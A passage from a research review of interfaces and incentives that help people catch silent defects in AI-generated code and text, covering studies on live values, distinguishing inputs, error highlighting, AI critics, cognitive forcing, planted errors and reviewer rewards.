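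A reviewer can judge a test by working out one answer and comparing it with the test's, but judging an assertion means finding an input for which it is false or being satisfied that there isn't one. For the `common` function, a wrong test might say that the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] should give [1, 1]. Anyone who remembers that the result has no repeats can reject that. The wrong assertion contains the same mistake, but to notice it the reviewer first has to think of a list with a repeat. Reviewers of assertions therefore still have to find the edge case themselves, which the proposal was meant to spare them.

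*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, comes closest to a direct comparison. Their tool, PICK, works much like TiCoder. It takes several candidate rules, generates examples on which the rules give different results, and asks the user to accept or reject each example. In the study, 50 people judged examples and another 50 chose directly from the list of rules. Some of the rules were regular expressions, which are compact patterns that define which text a program should accept. Others defined who may do what in a computer system.

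| What the rule describes | Chose from the rules | Judged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60–72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66–84% |
| Valid dates | 26% | 66–70% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66–70% |
| Access to grades | 46% | 66–68% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60–64% |

The ranges cover two versions of the tool, one that also showed the list of rules and one that hid it. Showing the list made no statistically significant difference. People who judged examples did better on all seven tasks, though on two of them the gain was not statistically significant in either version.

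In the first task, 19 of the 50 people who chose from the list picked a pattern that accepts only words with an even number of letters. It wrongly rejects "aba", for example, but to notice the error they would have had to think of an odd-length word themselves.

The result for dates needs more caution because none of the candidates was correct and the right outcome was to reject them all. In the access-control tasks, where one candidate was correct, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to end up rejecting everything. Some of the apparent success with dates could therefore come from inconsistent answers that happened to eliminate every candidate.

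Prasad and colleagues did not set out to compare tests with assertions, and their results can't separate the possible benefit of seeing concrete examples from that of seeing examples PICK selected to expose a difference between patterns. A reviewer shown only "abab" and "bbbb", which the right pattern and the popular wrong one both accept, might do no better than one who reads the patterns.

No study described here has compared how many reviewers catch the same mistake when it appears in a test and when it appears in an assertion. In an experiment using the `common` function, one group could judge the wrong assertion and another the test in which [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] give [1, 1]. A third group would see the assertion with those two lists but no expected result. If the third group did as well as the second, then reviewers lack the input, and a tool could keep the general assertion if it also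 suggested inputs to try.

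## Interfaces and task designs that prompt more thorough testing

To catch a silent defect by testing, a reviewer has to think of an input that exposes it, see what the program does with it, and recognise that the result is wrong. Some review aids make the program's behaviour easier to see, some supply unusual inputs or point to a suspicious part of the output, and others change the reviewer's instructions or incentives. Most trials of these aids are small, and they usually measured whether people caught a mistake, so it is often unclear which inputs people tried.

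### Live values beside the code

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that runs Python code continuously and shows each variable's value beside the line that sets it. In an ordinary editor, programmers have to add print statements and rerun the code to see those values.

Eight of the 17 participants, most of them students, had the live values. The other nine had a Run button and an output panel. Everyone saw the same five AI suggestions for each of two problems and had ten minutes per problem. One problem was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dog data with missing entries, and two of the suggestions were correct.

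All six failures came from the group without live values. Three people accepted a faulty letter-pair program, and three ran out of time on the dog table before working out which suggestions were correct. On each problem, three of the nine people without live values failed, compared with none of the eight who had them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both problems, so five of the nine failed at least once. Comparing five of nine with none of eight on the same test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers didn't plan that comparison, so it is mainly a reason to repeat the study with more people.

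The trial doesn't show that live values led anyone to try more unusual inputs. The string the researchers supplied already contained a tie, so every participant had the edge case from the start. Five of the eight people with live values noticed it when they saw two pairs with the same count. The other three found the problem with their own test cases or by reading the code. In the other group, two of the three people who missed it had run their program on the same string, but they saw only the final answer, which looked like any other pair of letters. One of them had also relied on a comment that wrongly described ties as resolved alphabetically.

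Live values therefore help reviewers most with recognising a failure. In the delivery example, a reviewer who enters orders of 20 and 80 would see correct values on every line and still have to think of trying 50. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't count the inputs that participants made up.

The display didn't significantly change how long people took, but it reduced the mental effort and frustration they reported on the dog table. The display needs a complete program and example inputs, and a long program produces many values to look through. Participants expected the letter-pair function to work on any string, but saw the table as a one-off job. There is little reason to test code on other tables if it will only ever run on one.

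### An input on which two programs disagree

Suppose a manager asks an AI system for the name of the highest-paid employee, and it writes two database queries:

```
A: SELECT name FROM staff ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1
B: SELECT name FROM staff
   WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM staff)
```

Query A sorts the staff by salary and takes the first row. Query B finds the highest salary and lists everyone who earns it. They give the same answer unless two people tie for the top salary.

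A tool can look for such a case automatically. It fills a table with made-up staff, runs both queries, and tries again until the answers differ. Salaries drawn from a wide range would seldom tie, so it helps to reuse a few values. Once the tool has found a table that separates the queries, it can delete rows one by one, keeping each deletion only if the answers still differ. It might end up with this:

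| Name | Salary |
|---|---|
| Ana | 40,000 |
| Ben | 40,000 |

When two employees tie for the highest salary, query A returns one name, say Ana, and query B returns both. The tool shows the manager the table and asks which answer is right. The manager has to decide what "the highest-paid employee" should mean in a tie, but doesn't have to read either query or come up with the tie.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposed several queries for each question about a database. A tool then searched for a small database on which the queries gave different answers, and people who couldn't program chose the answer they thought was right. The queries selected this way were correct 75% of the time, the same as those experts had originally written for the dataset. The process also exposed subtle mistakes in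 the experts' queries.

Since one wrong answer can make a tool like TiCoder discard the correct program, it is safer to adjust the probability of each program instead. Suppose the tool starts with a 70% chance that query A is right and a 30% chance for B, and people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. If the manager's answer favours B, its probability becomes

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

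A second answer in favour of B, from someone whose mistakes are independent of the manager's, would raise the probability of B to 97%, but getting it would require asking another question.

An older tool did something similar for regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. The tool in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) searched for patterns that fitted a user's examples, then generated more examples, including corner cases, to show what a pattern would accept or reject. Someone who wants product codes made of letters followed by digits, for instance, might learn that the pattern also accepts "AB". Twelve people tried the tool with and without the generated examples. They completed more tasks, took less time and felt more confident in the result when they had the examples. The patterns came from a search procedure instead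 of a language model, but users still had to judge code they hadn't written.

A reviewer with only one program can still use this method if the tool creates a second by changing a small detail, which software testers call mutation. Changing `>` to `>=` in the delivery code gives a program that differs from the original only for an order of exactly 50 pounds, so the tool would ask the reviewer what that customer should pay. Many such changes would lead to questions about behavior that is already correct, and each question would take some of the reviewer's time. None of the trials described here tested this with people reviewing AI-generated code.

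### Surprise, explain, reward

The spreadsheet researcher Margaret Burnett and her colleagues studied how to get people to test when they hadn't planned to. In their research spreadsheet, users ticked off values that looked right, and the border colour of each formula cell showed how thoroughly they had tested it. Users who got stuck could ask the system to suggest new input values.

In *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003) added assertions to spreadsheets, which were allowed ranges for a cell's value. The system guessed some ranges itself, and odd-looking guesses were meant to surprise users and make them curious. Users could point at a guess to see an explanation, and the reward for correcting it was that the spreadsheet could then flag values outside the range. The researchers found that this encouraged users to enter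 their own assertions, which helped them find errors. The study used ordinary spreadsheets and predates today's AI systems.

Both features can miss the defect in the delivery formula. If the charge is `=IF(A1>50,0,4)`, orders of 20 and 80 exercise both outcomes, so the border would show the cell as fully tested. A range of 0 to 4 for the charge wouldn't flag the defect either, because the wrong charge of 4 pounds is within it. People who test more because of the colours will find the defect only if they or the system happen to choose 50.

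### Highlighting errors and omissions in text

A highlight can direct a reviewer to a suspicious passage without requiring them to run anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment conducted with MIT researchers at the consulting firm Accenture. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports 140 participants. They were research professionals who had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use as much of ChatGPT's text as they liked.

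Orange highlighting marked statements in ChatGPT's answer that might be untrue. Details from the prompt that the answer left out appeared in blue below it. One group saw both, a second also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and known sources, and a third saw no highlighting.

| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | |
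| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

People without highlights also missed more errors than the two highlighted groups, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The article doesn't give the underlying error rates, so it's hard to tell how large those gains were.

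The improvement in catching omissions is large, and reviewers usually find omissions very hard to see. But people missed about half of them even when the page listed them. Some may have decided that a missing detail didn't matter, since they were free to leave things out. The tool also compared the answer with the prompt, so it couldn't reveal a necessary fact that was missing from both.

The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted to see how people would deal with them, but the article doesn't report how many people caught them. That number matters because no real tool will mark every error. The highlights in the experiment came partly from human work, and an automatic tool might miss more.

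Suppose reviewers working alone catch 40% of errors, but catch 80% of the errors that a tool marks. The table shows how the share they would catch overall depends on the missing figure.

| Share of errors the tool marks | Reviewers still catch 40% of unmarked errors | They catch only 20% of unmarked errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 56% |
| 30% | 52% | **38%** |

A good tool for marking possible errors helps reviewers catch more errors overall, even if they pay much less attention to unmarked text, but a poor one can leave them catching fewer than they would alone. An edge case that the tool misses would be in the unmarked text, which reviewers may check less closely.

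Participants with and without highlights gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that the MIT researcher Gosline took this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that the highlights helped with these two summaries without teaching people anything they could use elsewhere.

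Highlights that support an answer may make people too trusting. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with and without highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. Highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% but also tended to make people believe an answer was right.

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) tested highlights that marked where a translation seemed to differ in meaning from the original. The highlights helped people catch more critical errors, including reversed negations, which readers often overlook. Some participants complained of false alarms and worried that relying on the highlights would make them less alert to errors elsewhere.

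### Highlighting code that may need changing

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of AI-generated code to highlight. The first marked the words and symbols to which the language model had assigned the lowest probabilities. The second marked the parts that other programmers had changed when they fixed the same code. Thirty programmers each did three tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none.

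| Highlights | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Supplied tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Unlikely words and symbols | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Parts that others had changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. People worked significantly faster with highlights based on other people's changes than with highlights based on the model's probabilities, but not clearly faster than with no highlights. A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to mistakes because a good choice can still have a low probability. When a variable could have many good names, for example, each one is fairly unlikely.

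One task, writing a number in base 7, happened to include an edge case. The code added an unwanted zero to every result. Removing the zero made all the supplied tests pass, but the program still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine people with the better highlights submitted this version, as did three of the 10 with the other kind and two of the 11 with none. The highlights did not prevent the mistake, and it is unclear whether they contributed to it.

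The tool based its highlights on human edits, marking code only if at least four of six earlier programmers had changed it, so it would rarely point to a problem that most of them had overlooked. It might still be very good at finding mistakes that people already notice.

With the better highlights, people seem to have changed the highlighted code more often without neglecting the rest, according to a rough estimate from the averages that Vasconcelos and colleagues published. People left 87% of the unhighlighted code unchanged when they had these highlights, compared with 79% of all the code when they had none. But the 79% includes the faulty parts that the tool would have highlighted, and people kept only 53.5% of those. By the estimate, they kept about 87% of the remaining code, the same as with highlights.

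An AI system can also direct reviewers' attention by asking questions before it answers. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed responses that broke one of their requirements, sometimes after the system had asked clarifying questions. They identified the problem in 30% of faulty responses when the system had asked questions and 38% when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the system had asked questions, they identified 23% of the problems close to the subject of a question, compared with 37% of the others.

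Perhaps people assumed that the system had dealt with anything it had asked about. In the delivery example, a system might ask whether the 50-pound limit applies before or after a discount. After answering, a shop manager might be less likely to check what happens at the limit. The study is less clear about whether people missed these problems or noticed them but didn't name them, because the difference in what they said they had noticed (37% against 43%) wasn't significant.

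### Critics that name a fault

A critic is an AI model that reviews another model's output and describes possible errors. Its comments can give a human reviewer a specific input to test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and the critic flagged that a similarly named folder could bypass the check. A reviewer could then test a path such as `/safedir-old/passwords`, which begins with `/safedir` but is outside that folder.

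McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained their critic, CriticGPT, on code into which paid reviewers had inserted subtle bugs. It caught many more of these bugs than reviewers from the same group did working alone, even though the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. They also made a greater number of trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist, although fewer than the critic did.

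These reviewers often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, and their reviews were no more complete than the critic's. People therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, and few seem to have found problems the critic missed. The study measured the quality of written reviews, so it doesn't show how much additional faulty code people would have rejected.

In another of its tests, critics examined ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated as flawless. When a second person saw a critique that reported a problem, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when people re-rated flawless answers without critiques. This difference is weaker evidence for the critiques' effect than it looks, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic claimed to have found a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with.

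*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that an AI critic can shift reviewers' attention. Its 29 participants, nearly all working as professional developers, reviewed human-written programs in which the researchers had planted problems ranging from misleading comments to logic errors. For some programs, the participants started from a review written by ChatGPT.

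Reviewers typically found 50% of the inserted problems with or without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, and the reviewers who used them kept most of the comments but added few of the missing problems. If they had searched for the remaining 58% as well as unaided reviewers did, they would have found about half of those and reached roughly 71% overall. In total, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for reviewers without AI help.

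One problem ChatGPT missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16. Running a single number through the program would have exposed it. ChatGPT was better at making minor suggestions, such as adding more comments to code that was already clear.

The help didn't save time either. Even when the researchers supplied a complete and correct review, which they presented as AI-generated, developers took about as long because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With that review, they did report nearly all the problems. Current critics are much better than the 2024 version of ChatGPT, so they probably leave fewer problems for people to find, but a reviewer who stops searching could still miss those that remain.

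*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asked people to judge answers, critiques of answers and critiques of those critiques. On mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, a small AI model's answers were 46% accurate. People who judged those answers were right 53% of the time, and people who judged the model's critiques were right 56% of the time. These comparisons are between people and the model's previous output, so they don't show how much the critiques helped people.

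### Evidence without a verdict

It may be better to give reviewers the evidence and let them reach their own verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of that work.

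The main analysis used 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Showing people its search results and selected quotations significantly improved their accuracy, to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotations did no detectable harm.

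Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, despite warnings that it could make mistakes. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments avoided the harm but gave no benefit.

Once the pool of raters had gained more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped on the difficult ones. On those difficult sentences, showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help. An aid that works in a short trial with beginners may need testing again after people have used it for a while.

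For code, the equivalent of a quotation might be "an order of 50 pays 4", with no judgement about whether that is right. The reviewer would see the revealing input and its result but would still have to check them against the shop's terms. Jain and colleagues tested only factual sentences, so it is unclear whether this would work better than a critic's comment on code.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

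Another way to limit a critic's influence is to make people decide before they see its output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Their 199 participants made decisions about meals with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with only an explanation. They rated the designs that helped most as the least pleasant. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

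Reviewers can easily decide on their own answer before seeing the AI's when there are only a few possible answers. For a program, they could write down the expected results for two or three inputs before looking at the code. A reviewer who has written that an input of 50 should result in no charge will notice when the program charges 4 pounds. This helps only if the reviewer thinks of testing 50, which they can't learn from the faulty code.

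Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. This would preserve the wider search that people made without AI, and the AI review could then add whatever they had missed. It would also require a full human review every time. They didn't test this arrangement in their experiment.

Adding an obstacle without giving people a better way to check may achieve less. Collins et al. (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences Through Frictions*, made it harder to open a language model's answers while people worked on questions about several topics. People opened fewer answers, but their accuracy barely changed. They also behaved differently on topics where the researchers had added no obstacle, so an obstacle meant for risky questions might also discourage people from using AI for questions it answers well.

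### Checklists and reading the tests first

Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared unguided code review with two kinds of checklist in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?* Some developers received an ordinary checklist and others one that guided them through the code step by step. The guided checklist worked better on a simple review and the ordinary one on a complex review, but the researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. Most participants had little or no reviewing experience, and the code wasn't AI-generated.

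The wording of a checklist probably matters a great deal. A reviewer who has run an order of 80 can honestly tick "Have you tested the code?" Asking "For each limit in the requirements, what happens exactly at the limit?" leads the reviewer to try an order of 50. But that question wouldn't help with the gym billing program that ignored refunds, and a list that covered every kind of mistake would take a long time to complete.

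Reviewers can also read the tests before the main code. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tried this with 93 developers in *Test-Driven Code Review*, again using human-written code. Developers who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the main code, but they noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code, such as confusing structure.

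Reading the tests first could be riskier when an AI system wrote both the tests and the code, because if a test repeats the code's mistake, the reviewer may conclude that the mistaken behavior is intended. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers rarely write tests before prompting an AI tool, which instead generates the tests along with the code.

### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon. Screeners see weapons more often as a result, and their responses show how well each of them detects weapons. A software team could similarly insert known mistakes into AI-generated code before review and remove them afterwards.

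Planted defects also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted defects and 3 real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, they have probably found 60% of the real defects too. That implies 3 / 0.6 = 5 real defects, 2 of them undetected. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by several.

The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed the billing defect far more often than the defect involving touching classes. A team that planted only defects like the billing one would greatly overestimate its reviewers' ability to catch mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting inserted bugs than naturally occurring ones, but a person had already caught all of the natural ones.

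In the AI studies described here, researchers planted errors to measure people's performance or train a critic. No study compared reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues saw participants do better in a second round after receiving their results, and expecting planted errors may have helped, since one person had begun to suspect a trap. At work, planted errors would take time to create and remove, and a forgotten one would become a real defect.

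### Rewards for finding faults

Paying people for accuracy can make careful checking more worthwhile. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The money at stake, the difficulty of the maze and the difficulty of the explanation all affected how often people followed wrong advice. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain.

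Paying reviewers isn't enough when they don't know what to test. Wen and colleagues paid programmers for correct verdicts, but the programmers still accepted many wrong programs. The study had no unpaid group, so the payments may have helped somewhat.

A bonus for each fault found would reward the search for edge cases more directly, but it would also encourage people to report things that aren't faults. Suppose a reviewer earns 5 pounds for each confirmed defect and loses 1 pound for each false report. Reporting a suspicion pays whenever the chance p that it is right satisfies

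5p > 1 − p, so p > 1/6

The reviewer would therefore gain by reporting suspicions even if up to five in six were wrong, and someone else would have to check them all. A larger penalty would reduce false reports but might discourage people from mentioning unusual cases they aren't sure about. McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off with AI critics, which caught more bugs but raised more false alarms when they made more claims.
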